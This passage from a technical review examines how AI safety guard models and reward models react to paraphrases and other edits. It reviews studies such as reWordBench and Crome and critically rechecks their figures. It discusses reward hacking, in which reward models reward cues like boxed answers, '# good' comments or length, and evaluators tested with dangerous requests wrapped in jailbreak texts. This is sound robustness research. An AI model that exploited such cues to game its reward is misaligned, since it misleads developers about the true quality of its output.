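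They also wrote sets of refusals by hand and tested them as answers to many prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that." an average score of 0.981, yet for at least one prompt that refusal's score was 0.96 lower than another refusal's. A refusal is safe whatever the user asked, so this gap is a serious error, and an average over many prompts can hide it.

To produce training data, Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a data set of hate speech. The same model reworded each answer and then checked which rewordings kept the meaning. They tested this check on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. When they counted pairs rated at least 4 as equivalent, the threshold they use in practice, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted were equivalent. They report over 90% precision on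 highly similar pairs, but their detailed results show precision that high when they lowered the threshold to 3 or kept only the model's most confident decisions. Keeping only those decisions lost over 90% of the real paraphrases.

The 64% precision probably understates the quality of the training data, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, while most deliberate paraphrases should be. The model accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and 10% of the others. If 80% of its rewordings preserve the meaning and these rates still apply, about 96% of the accepted ones will be correct. However, the model may wrongly accept more than 10% of failed paraphrases, because they usually look a lot like the original and the same error in interpreting a sentence may affect both the rewording and the check.

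Pinneri and Louizos measured sensitivity to wording with the label flip rate, the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase receives the opposite verdict. They calculated it separately for answers that the guard scored from 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe), between 0.25 and 0.75 (ambiguous), and from 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe). The measure is strict, and it rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, the rate would be 5% with one paraphrase and 40% with ten.

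### What score to train towards

The training uses no human labels. For an answer with n paraphrases and scores p₁ to pₙ, Pinneri and Louizos choose a common target p̂ and minimise

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

This is a consistency loss, like the one in logit pairing, but it has no term that penalizes predictions that differ from the label, so a guard that scores every text 1 has a loss of zero.

The choice of target therefore matters a great deal. The simplest options are the mean and the median of the scores. Pinneri and Louizos propose a third, which they call skew-aware. They convert each score to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and compare the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ of the logits using Bowley's skewness:

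B = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂)/(Q₃ − Q₁).

B ranges from −1 to 1. If B is clearly positive, a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, and the target is a low score, such as the 25th percentile. If B is clearly negative, the target is a high score, such as the 75th percentile. If the set is roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

Suppose that five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95. Their logits are −1.39, −0.85, −0.62, 2.20 and 2.94, so the quartiles are −0.85, −0.62 and 2.20, and

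B = (−0.85 + 2.20 + 1.24)/(2.20 + 0.85) = 0.85.

The skew-aware target is the 25th percentile, 0.30. Training towards it would lower the two high scores until the guard classified all five paraphrases as unsafe. Training towards the median, 0.35, would have the same result. But training towards the mean, 0.54, would make the guard classify all five as safe, although it had flagged three of them.

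The method is only partly conservative, although Pinneri and Louizos call it that. With scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80, B is −0.85 and the target is 0.70. Training toward that target would teach the guard to pass the two low-scoring wordings it had flagged, whereas training toward the mean, 0.46, would teach it to flag all five. The rule mostly follows the larger group of scores. If those two wordings were the only ones that made the harm clear enough for the guard to notice, training would reverse its only correct verdicts.

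### Consistency without judgment

Training towards the mean produced the most consistent guards in some respects. For ambiguous answers, the three larger guards had a flip rate of 13.8%, compared with 28.7% when trained towards the skew-aware target. The three smaller guards had a flip rate of 3.2%, compared with 31.7%. However, training towards the mean pushed scores towards "safe". Some guards no longer rated any of the original answers as confidently unsafe, so Pinneri and Louizos could not calculate those guards' flip rate for confidently unsafe answers.

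They call this robustness in a trivial sense. A guard flips less often when it tends to call everything safe, as classifier C did in the invented example. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers that people labelled as safe or unsafe, accuracy fell by 0.7% of its starting value for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Training towards the median reduced accuracy by a similar amount. These drops are small, given that some guards gave no confident "unsafe" verdicts on the paraphrase data after training.

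The skew-aware target lowered the average flip rate for all six guards and raised accuracy for five:

| Guard model | Average flip rate, before | After | BeaverTails accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.53% | 24.66% | 72.49% | 74.54% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.91% | 18.18% | 68.72% | 72.03% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.87% | 9.14% | 80.77% | 82.89% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.36% | 15.21% | 79.94% | 79.81% |
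| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.82% | 15.65% | 47.73% | 49.06% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 34.99% | 6.54% | 47.96% | 49.12% |

ShieldGemma was wrong about more than half of the answers both before and after training, so its greater consistency is of little use. Some of the reported averages also don't match the flip rates they summarize. The trained Llama Guard 8B has flip rates of 22.22%, 60.75% and 0.56% in the three groups, which average 27.84%, not the reported 24.66%. For Granite Guardian 8B, the same calculation gives 5.27%, not the reported 9.14%.

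### Fewer flips or different groups

A more serious problem is that the average flip rate can fall without any verdict changing, as Pinneri and Louizos show with a control. Their control, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T and converts the result back into a probability. With T = 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43, which moves the answer from the confidently unsafe group to the ambiguous one. The verdict is still unsafe, because scaling never moves a score across the 0.5 threshold, so no flip appears or disappears. Yet scaling lowered the average flip rate of the untrained Llama Guard 8B from 44.53% to 20.31%, below the rate after consistency training.

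The average can fall this far because it weights the three groups equally, whatever their size, and scaling moves answers between them. Pinneri and Louizos therefore also divided the answers at 0.5, since scaling doesn't move answers across that threshold. Consistency training lowered the flip rate for all six guards among answers the guard scored below 0.5, but raised it for five of the six among answers scored 0.5 or higher.

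For Llama Guard 8B, training lowered the flip rate from 59.09% to 50.00% among answers judged unsafe but raised it from 0.54% to 1.59% among answers judged safe. If the guard judged fewer than about 10% of the answers unsafe, and this share stayed the same, the training increased the total number of answers with a flip. An unsafe share that low seems likely, because the scaled guard's flip rate of 0.05% among confidently safe answers requires at least 1,800 answers in that group, while 59.09% could be as few as 13 of 22.

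The accuracy gains also need an explanation, since the training used no labels. Pinneri and Louizos argue that the training must have changed what the guard represents, because adjusting confidence alone cannot change accuracy. Temperature scaling does leave accuracy unchanged, but a general shift towards "unsafe" can change it, and would raise the accuracy of a guard that lets too much unsafe text through.

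The results for Llama Guard 8B look like such a shift. If F1 on BeaverTails treats "safe" as the positive class, the published F1 and accuracy imply that correct "unsafe" verdicts rose from 31.6% to 35.0% of all answers, while correct "safe" verdicts fell from 40.9% to 39.5%. The trained guard caught more harmful answers but also raised more false alarms. One control would be to adjust the untrained guard's threshold until it flags as many answers as the trained one, then compare their accuracy. If the accuracy is the same, the training achieved little on this benchmark that changing the threshold wouldn't.

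Pinneri and Louizos also found that the training brought some guards' confidence closer to their accuracy. The gap between the two shrank by about a third for the small Llama Guard, but it grew for both Granite guards, from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the larger, so agreement between paraphrases doesn't seem to guarantee accurate confidence.

### Pirates and lawyers

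A guard might learn to ignore only the kinds of rewording that Qwen produced in training. To test this, Pinneri and Louizos rewrote answers in four styles held out of training: Shakespearean English, legal language, exaggerated drama and pirate talk. Garg and colleagues similarly held out 12 identity words. The table gives the flip rates before and after training.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
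|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.33% → 37.04% | 84.21% → 74.58% | 6.47% → 10.04% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.85% → 27.27% | 91.30% → 82.26% | 13.26% → 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.00% → 16.67% | 68.94% → 72.03% | 18.90% → 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.27% → 16.67% | 88.08% → 78.39% | 49.44% → 30.29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31% → 18.18% | 84.44% → 55.96% | 9.69% → 3.97% |
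| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55% → 25.00% | 90.70% → 56.34% | 11.52% → 10.18% |

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalise. They do in all six guards for confidently unsafe answers, which matter most for security because a flip there lets a harmful answer through in another style. But among confidently safe answers, the flip rate rose for both Llama Guards and the larger Granite Guardian. These three guards became more likely to raise a false alarm when a harmless answer appeared in an unusual style, which is what a shift towards "unsafe" would produce.

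The benefit was also often smaller on new styles than on ordinary paraphrases. With the three groups weighted equally, training lowered Llama Guard 8B's average flip rate by 37% on ordinary paraphrases (using the corrected 27.84%) and by 18% on the new styles. Granite Guardian 8B improved greatly on ordinary paraphrases, but its average flip rate on the new styles rose from 35.9% to 38.5%.

The comparisons have limits even where the rates fell. Each guard's own scores determine the groups, so a group may contain different answers after training. Some groups seem to be small, since 58.33% could be 7 of 12 and 37.04% could be 10 of 27. If Qwen wrote the new versions too, they may share patterns with the training paraphrases despite the change of style. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge this risk and recommend testing on human-written variants.

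### Similar words, different verdicts

None of these tests can detect over-invariance directly, because they count every change in verdict as an error. A direct test for it uses texts with similar wording but different correct verdicts.

Röttger and colleagues published two such test suites, HateCheck for hate speech detectors and XSTest for language models. HateCheck includes harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as those that quote an insult to condemn it. XSTest pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, with requests that are dangerous. A guard that reacts only to the word "kill" would treat that request the same as a dangerous one containing the word. Pinneri and Louizos did not run either test before or after their training. Li and colleagues included XSTest in the training data for their guard, LPG, so it is not an unseen test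 for LPG.

One of Pinneri and Louizos's examples shows why the test matters. It paraphrases "Don't let anyone in." as "Prevent any unauthorized access." The first sentence excludes everyone, while the second excludes only people without permission. Before training, Llama Guard 8B scored them 0.21 and 0.90, giving them opposite verdicts. After training, it scored them 0.12 and 0.44, classifying both as unsafe. The correct verdicts could depend on the user's prompt, but the second sentence is normally a routine security instruction. Pinneri and Louizos list the pair as a success because the scores moved closer together, but it may instead be a case of over-invariance.

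Feng and colleagues trained their guard, AdaGuard, on two kinds of edits. The first kind reordered rules and gave them new identifiers, which should not affect whether an agent has broken them. The second kind can reverse the correct verdict. These edits either changed a permission in the policy and left the record of the agent's actions alone, or kept the policy and changed the record, for example from carrying out a request to refusing it.

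AdaGuard-8B was correct on 89.5% of 1,000 test cases built in the same way, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. If all the cases came in pairs with opposite verdicts, AdaGuard must have judged both members correctly in at least 79% of the pairs, because its 105 errors could affect at most 105 of the 500 pairs. A guard that always gave both members the same verdict would never get both right. But AdaGuard had trained on cases built by the same process, and DynaGuard was ahead on DynaBench, with 80.1% accuracy to AdaGuard's 76.8%. Feng and colleagues say that experiments removing one part of the training at a time are still needed, so it is unknown how much the reordering and the new identifiers contributed.

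## Reward models trained to score paraphrases alike

A reward model's scores affect every later answer of the model trained on them, while a guard model's verdict usually affects only the text it judges. Developers train the answering model to write answers that score highly, so if the reward model responds to a cue, the answering model can learn to produce that cue.

### Learning a score from comparisons

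Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. For each prompt x, an annotator sees two answers and picks the better one, which gives a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The reward model R assigns each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry model, which *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) sets out in its standard form, then converts the difference between the scores into the probability that people prefer y_w:

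P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the average of −log P over all comparisons. If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, P is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are reversed, P is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. For the same reason, a cue affects the loss only if one answer has it and the other doesn't. Suppose annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of comparisons and nothing else distinguished the answers. The loss would then be lowest if the longer answer always scored log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, more than the shorter one.

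A bonus of 0.4 would rarely change the result of a comparison between a good answer and a bad one, but it matters more once another model learns from the scores. A toxicity classifier encounters a cue about as often as people write it, unless someone deliberately searches for wording that passes. Training against a reward model is meant to search for whatever scores well. The simplest such search is best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the score were the sum of an answer's quality and an unrelated cue, both normally distributed with equal variance, the best-scoring of 64 answers would on average be 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and the cue. Selecting on quality alone would raise the quality figure to 2.3.

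Researchers call it reward hacking when the cue raises scores while quality stays the same or falls. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) attributes it to features such as length or style that influence the predicted reward but not the true one. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss are prone to this kind of over-optimisation and generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs.

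### Twenty-eight ways to rewrite a comparison

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured how easily such cues change a reward model's preference. They took RewardBench, the benchmark of better and worse answers that Mire and colleagues translated into African American Language, and rewrote its examples in 28 ways.

Nine of these transformations use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks around the text or a meaningless phrase at the end. Ten imitate noise that a deployed system might encounter, including typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

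Wu and colleagues mainly tested whether the better answer still scored higher, not whether each score stayed the same. Wrapping an answer in ten quotation marks keeps its meaning but makes it look worse, so a somewhat lower score may be fair. But if both answers are wrapped this way, their order should not change. Testing the order also fits the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between two scores. However, scores can shift a lot without changing the order, and Wu and colleagues warn that this may make training on them unstable.

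The tests covered ten of the leading reward models on RewardBench as of December 2024, and GPT-4o as a judge. Paraphrasing lowered the ten reward models' accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points and GPT-4o's by about 7. Among the seven models that score each answer separately, the most accurate on the original examples lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

Some of these losses may be justified, because the noisier transformations sometimes change the meaning. Repeated translation into Spanish and back turned the request "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into the statement "It names two animal species that live in the ocean."

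The drop in accuracy is also a net figure, like the accuracy losses of the vulnerability detectors. When Wu and colleagues added phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompts and answers, the accuracy of one model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 70.6% to 83.5%. At least 12.9% of its preferences must have changed, yet its negative drop made it look more robust than a model whose preferences never changed.

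### Renamed variables and boxed answers

One transformation renames the variables in Python code and removes unnecessary spaces. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the prompt requests a function that returns only the integers in a list. The better answer does this, while the worse one builds the correct list in a variable called "out" but returns the original list. The transformation renames "out" to "B", but the program still returns the wrong list.

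Most of the ten reward models handled this well, with accuracy falling by less than 3 points for five and rising by 3 for another. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 164 Python pairs, so 3 points would be about five pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the largest of the seven models that score answers separately, had the biggest drop, from 79.9% to 62.2%.

But adding comments, which also leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, had a large effect. Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to each line of the better program and "# good" to each line of the worse one. Accuracy fell by about 30 points or more for every model, and for one it fell from 96.3% to 10.4%. When both programs had the comment "# bad", accuracy changed by less than 8 points for nine of the eleven models, presumably because the comment's effects on the two programs' scores mostly cancelled out. A developer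 who tested only renamed variables would have concluded that most of these models judge what code does.

The mathematics examples in RewardBench already contained a cue when Wu and colleagues used them. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a model that only recognised the box would rank every pair correctly. In one problem, a triangle is inscribed in a circle, with one side as the diameter and an angle of 14° at A. The correct solution gives the angle at B as 76°, in a box, and the incorrect one gives 90°, under the heading.

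To test for this, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the answers alone. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 95.3% to 72.7%, so its preference depended on the format in at least 22.6% of the pairs. It must also have used something other than the format, because otherwise its accuracy after the swap would have been close to zero. If the box adds a fixed bonus to the score, the model's accuracy when both solutions have the same format would be between the two figures, because the bonus helps the correct solution before the swap and the incorrect one afterwards. Another model, internlm2-20b-reward, was slightly more accurate after the swap (94.9%, up from 94.0%), so a reward model can do well on these problems without the cue.

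To test safety, Wu and colleagues placed dangerous requests inside texts that people have used to make chatbots ignore their rules. A refusal should still score higher than a harmful answer. Under one of these texts, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter evaluator fell from 90.6% to 8.2%, while that of QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. A rise is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues left out the harmless requests from XSTest, so a model that always preferred refusals would score 100%.

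### A penalty for unequal scores

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They used HelpSteer2, a data set in which each answer has ratings instead of a rival answer, so their training loss is not the Bradley-Terry loss. The standard version minimises the average of (R(x, y) − s)², where s is the rating. (HelpSteer2 has five ratings per answer, which the model predicts separately and a fixed formula combines into one score.)

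Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a paraphrase ỹ of each answer, and the regularised model minimised the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²,

with α = 10. To check whether extra data alone would help as much, they also trained a model by augmentation, which minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + (R(x, ỹ) − s)².

A change to the model can lower one loss and raise the other. Suppose an answer has a rating of 4, and the model scores it 3.5 and its paraphrase 2.5. The regularised loss is 0.25 + 10 = 10.25, and the augmentation loss is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. If the model lowers the first score to 2.5 as well, the regularised loss falls to 2.25 while the augmentation loss rises to 4.5. The regularised loss can therefore fall when a model gives both texts the same wrong score. The rating still pushes that score towards 4, whereas nothing pushed the guards of Pinneri and Louizos towards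 a correct score.

A model could also reduce the penalty by squeezing all its scores closer together. This would shrink any gap measured in raw scores, much as temperature scaling made guards look more consistent. It wouldn't affect the ranking test, because the same answer would still score higher.

### The accuracy behind a smaller drop

The table first gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench before and after the transformations. The next two columns give the drop in percentage points on paraphrases and on all other transformations, which the models did not see in training. The last column gives the overall drop. Chat Hard contains conversations in which the answers differ subtly, and Reasoning contains code and mathematics.

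| Category | Training | Original | Transformed | Drop, paraphrases | Drop, other edits | Drop, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Chat | Augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 3.1 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Chat | Regularised | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Chat Hard | Augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 6.8 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
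| Chat Hard | Regularised | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Safety | Augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 2.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Safety | Regularised | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 | 20.7 |
| Reasoning | Augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.9 | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| Reasoning | Regularised | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 16.6 | 15.8 |

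Regularisation gave the smallest overall drop in every category and roughly halved the drop in Chat and Chat Hard. Wu and colleagues stress that it also helped with edits very different from paraphrases. This is better than the result for the vulnerability detectors, where training on one edit often failed to help with another.

But the drop is accuracy on the original examples minus accuracy on the transformed ones, so it can shrink because the model gets worse on the originals. A model that guessed on every pair would have no drop. Augmentation cut the Chat Hard drop by 3.7 points, almost entirely because accuracy on the originals fell by 3.1 points. Accuracy on the transformed examples rose by only 0.5 points, to 54.6%, where guessing would give 50%. With regularisation, more than half of the reduction in the Chat Hard drop also came from lower accuracy on the originals.

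In Safety, the regularised model's accuracy fell by 5.7 points on the original examples and by 2.2 on the transformed ones. The drop from original to transformed accuracy shrank only because accuracy fell more on the originals, so a developer who looked at that drop alone would count this as a success.

Random guessing provides a baseline for these results. If the standard model had decided a random 16.5% of its Safety preferences by coin flip, its accuracy on the original pairs would have fallen to 78.9%, the same as the regularised model's. Its accuracy on the transformed pairs would have been about 71.1%, a drop of about 7.8 points. The regularised model scored 73.1% on the transformed pairs, a drop of 5.8 points, so it had learned something more useful than guessing. It still ranked fewer transformed Safety pairs correctly than the standard model.

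Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety did worse because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. They also note that the dataset has no explicit code or mathematics examples, yet Reasoning improved.

In the other three categories, transformed accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.3 points, which a general loss of quality can't explain. The clearest case is a transformation that places the better answer above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%, far below chance. With α at 10, it fell from 82.6% to 65.8%, and with α at 20, it fell from 80.2% to 72.0%. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy on the original examples by about 5 points and raised it on the transformed ones by about 44.

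The paraphrase column is more puzzling. In Chat Hard, training on paraphrases almost halved the drop on other edits but barely changed the drop on paraphrases, although the same language model wrote the paraphrases for training and testing. Some of those paraphrases may have removed the subtle difference that made one answer better, and then no training should remove the drop. (The paraphrase figures for Reasoning are unclear, since Wu and colleagues list paraphrasing as a transformation that they did not apply to mathematics or code.)

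Whether the lower accuracy on the originals is a real loss depends on how the standard model got those pairs right. Wu and colleagues consider transformed accuracy the better measure of quality, because models can exploit accidental patterns in RewardBench such as the boxed answers. If the regularised model lost only pairs that the standard model had ranked correctly because of a cue, the fall is no cause for concern. But the fall could also be over-invariance, since penalising different scores for similar texts might teach a model to overlook small differences that matter. Chat Hard, where the differences are subtle, had the second-largest fall. Someone could check the pairs that only the standard model ranked correctly, as Garg and colleagues did with toxic comments, and count how many still have a clear winner after the cue is removed. Training could also include edits that change an answer's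 quality.

### Answers chosen with the new model

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the regularised reward model helps another model produce better answers. This kind of test can reveal a hidden cue without anyone having to guess what it is. If the reward model has swapped one cue for another, best-of-n will select answers that contain the new cue, and a good independent judge should find them no better than before.

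A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, which came from RewardBench or another collection, UltraFeedback. The regularised and standard reward models each selected one answer, and an LLM judge chose between the two. In a further experiment, the language model was trained separately on each reward model's selections, and the judge compared single answers from the two resulting models.

The regularised model did better than the standard one in every setting, winning up to 59% of these comparisons. That margin is modest, since two equally good models would each win half of the comparisons that aren't ties.

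Wu and colleagues' evidence is weaker because their only judge in the March 2025 version of the paper, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, also wrote the training paraphrases. The penalty trains the reward model not to lower an answer's score when Llama rewords it. The reward model may therefore select more answers in Llama's style, and a Llama judge may favour them for that style, as the judges in Mahbub and Feng's study favoured their own wording.

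The November 2025 version adds a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also favoured the regularised model in the main comparisons. But LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the test on pairs of answers that differed by at most three tokens. The table gives the regularised model's win rates on those pairs.

| Setting | Llama as judge | Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|
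| Best of 64, RewardBench prompts | 58% | 50% |
| Best of 64, UltraFeedback prompts | 57% | 54% |
| Trained on selected answers | 52% | 47% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that their model still does better when length is controlled. Llama's verdicts support this, but Qwen's verdicts average 50.3%, which is no advantage. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons and has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points, so the results don't rule out a small benefit. Wu and colleagues used no human judges and say human evaluation might add insight.

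Best-of-64 is also a mild form of optimisation, because it selects among answers the language model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can push the model towards answers it would almost never have produced. Wu and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, though they expect similar results. A fuller test would gradually increase the optimisation, have people judge the answers, and record how often the selected answers contain known cues such as length or a boxed result.

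### Later tests and repairs

Other researchers have since confirmed that RewardBench makes reward models look better than they are. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Its scores also correlate strongly with how well the models work in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Testing Wu and colleagues' three models on RewardBench 2 would help show whether the regularised model's lower accuracy on RewardBench is a real loss. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a version of reWordBench rebuilt with GPT-4o paraphrases, but uses it to compare other training methods, not the penalty on paraphrases.

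A reward model can become much less confident in the better answer and still prefer it, so counting changed preferences misses some of an edit's effect. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore compare the Bradley-Terry probability of the better answer before and after an edit. They divide the average fall by the standard deviation across pairs to get an effect size, and test whether the fall is statistically significant. A model fails only if the fall is significant and the effect size exceeds a limit that the user sets. An average fall of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would be highly significant across 2,500 pairs, but its effect size is only 0.1, which many users would accept.

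Zang and colleagues report that reward models with worse results on their test also do worse when developers use them to train other models. But like the drop in accuracy, the test can't catch a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5. Such a model would always pass because it can't become less confident.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a much harder test, in which the paraphrases depend on the model being tested. The method finds the words that most affect an answer's score, has GPT-4o reword them, and repeats this until the preference flips. This search can show that a harmful rewording exists, but not how often one would occur by chance. The result is relevant to reward models because training against their scores is also a search.

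*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also proposes a repair that needs no retraining. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method finds the features that are unusually active in the altered answers and suppresses them. The paper reports that this substantially reduces wrong preferences and preserves performance on unaltered inputs. But the features to suppress are chosen using examples of known edits, so a convincing test would need a type of edit that was not among those examples.

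Consistency and accuracy also differ in models that score robots. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score whether a robot's recorded movements fulfil an instruction, rewording the instruction while keeping the recording the same. Many general-purpose models changed their scores considerably, while two models trained to score robots were much more stable. Some models were accurate on average but sensitive to wording, and others were stable but systematically wrong.

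*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. Its method, REFORM, searches for answers that a reward model scores wrongly, such as a harmful answer with a high score, and trains the model further on a small number of them. This improved robustness by 35 to 45% on average, apparently without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Models trained using the repaired reward model also gave answers as good as before, including after reinforcement learning, which Wu and colleagues had not tried. However, the 2025 version of the paper used only 512 test examples from each data set. At 70% accuracy, that gives a margin of error of about 4 points, so a loss as large as the regularised model's in Chat could easily go unnoticed.

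## Reward models trained on edits that matter and edits that do not

The paraphrase penalty of Wu and colleagues only pushes the scores of similar answers closer together. Other researchers train on both harmless edits and edits that change the correct verdict, so that a model learns which differences matter.

### A guarantee that covered the wrong edits

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured over-invariance on images of handwritten digits. Developers of robust image classifiers usually set a limit ε on how much each pixel's brightness may change, on a scale from 0 to 1, and train the classifier to keep the same label under any change within that limit. One such classifier was mathematically proven to give the original label on at least 87% of test images, even with ε at 0.4.

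Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within this limit that make people see a different digit. They altered 100 images with an automatic search, and for 37 of these at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new digit. The classifier kept the original label on 96 of the 100, so it recognised at most four of the new digits. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same even for edits that change the correct label.

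Other robust classifiers had the same problem. On the automatically altered images that people read as a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, and five robust ones agreed 8 to 27% of the time. All of them were 99% accurate on ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the digit in the data set and survive large changes, but don't define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this data set.

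They also prove that a better measure of similarity cannot fix this on its own. A distance that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could copy the label of the nearest known example. A similar argument applies to Φ, the set of permitted renamings. To identify every harmless edit, a tool would have to determine whether any two texts deserve the same verdict, and a tool that could always determine that could grade any text perfectly by comparing it with one graded example of each verdict. A narrow Φ can still be right, as it is for renamed variables.

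### Synonyms together, antonyms apart

Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in text, where training on synonym swaps made models more likely to overlook antonyms. They also proposed a remedy, balanced adversarial training. For each training text x, it creates one version x_s with synonyms and another version x_a with an antonym. If d is the distance between the network's internal representations of two texts, the training adds to the ordinary loss

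α d(x, x_s) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_a)).

The α term pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the β term pushes the antonym version away until the distance reaches m. The table gives the success rates of synonym attacks, which succeed when the model's answer changes, and antonym attacks, which succeed when it stays the same.

| Model | Training | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
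| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | Synonyms only | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Both | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | Synonyms only | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Both | 27.3% | 38.7% |

Balanced training reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, so a model can improve on one without getting worse on the other. But it lost most of the protection against synonyms, and almost all of it for RoBERTa. The attacks also used the same two kinds of edit as the training, so the results may not apply to other kinds. Chen and colleagues also tried toxicity detection but left it out because an attack that added toxic words almost always succeeded, leaving no trade-off to measure.

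### One question through Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a 2025 method that trains reward models on both kinds of edit. It starts from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 comparisons between answers, and uses the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits.

In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Both answers have a table listing greenhouse gases and changes in land use. The preferred answer also explains that the gases trap heat and mentions that there are other causes. The rejected answer leaves this out and refers the user to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

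Gemini takes the question and both answers and outputs five attributes that should determine quality, with a weight for each. Here they are accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). The later training does not use the weights. Gemini also lists what would raise or lower each attribute. For example, explaining how the gases trap heat raises accuracy.

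Gemini then edits one attribute at a time, making the preferred answer worse or the rejected answer better, which gives ten edited answers. In the less accurate version, the gases cause warming because they "make the sky brighter". In the version with worse format, the text is nearly the same but the table is gone. To train sensitivity to these attributes, each edited answer is compared with its original, and the reward model should prefer the better version. A language model checks whether each edit changed the intended attribute and nothing else. Nine of the ten edits passed, and the one that failed was an attempt to make the rejected answer more concise.

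Crome trains invariance by pairing two answers to the same question, such as one about global warming, with an unrelated question, such as how long to boil pasta. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the label is a tie. This should teach the reward model that a table or a longer text has no value by itself, without anyone having to list the features that should not matter.

Finally, a reward model trained only on the original comparisons predicts the result of each new comparison. Crome keeps a new comparison only if this prediction differs from the label by more than 0.2, where the label is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

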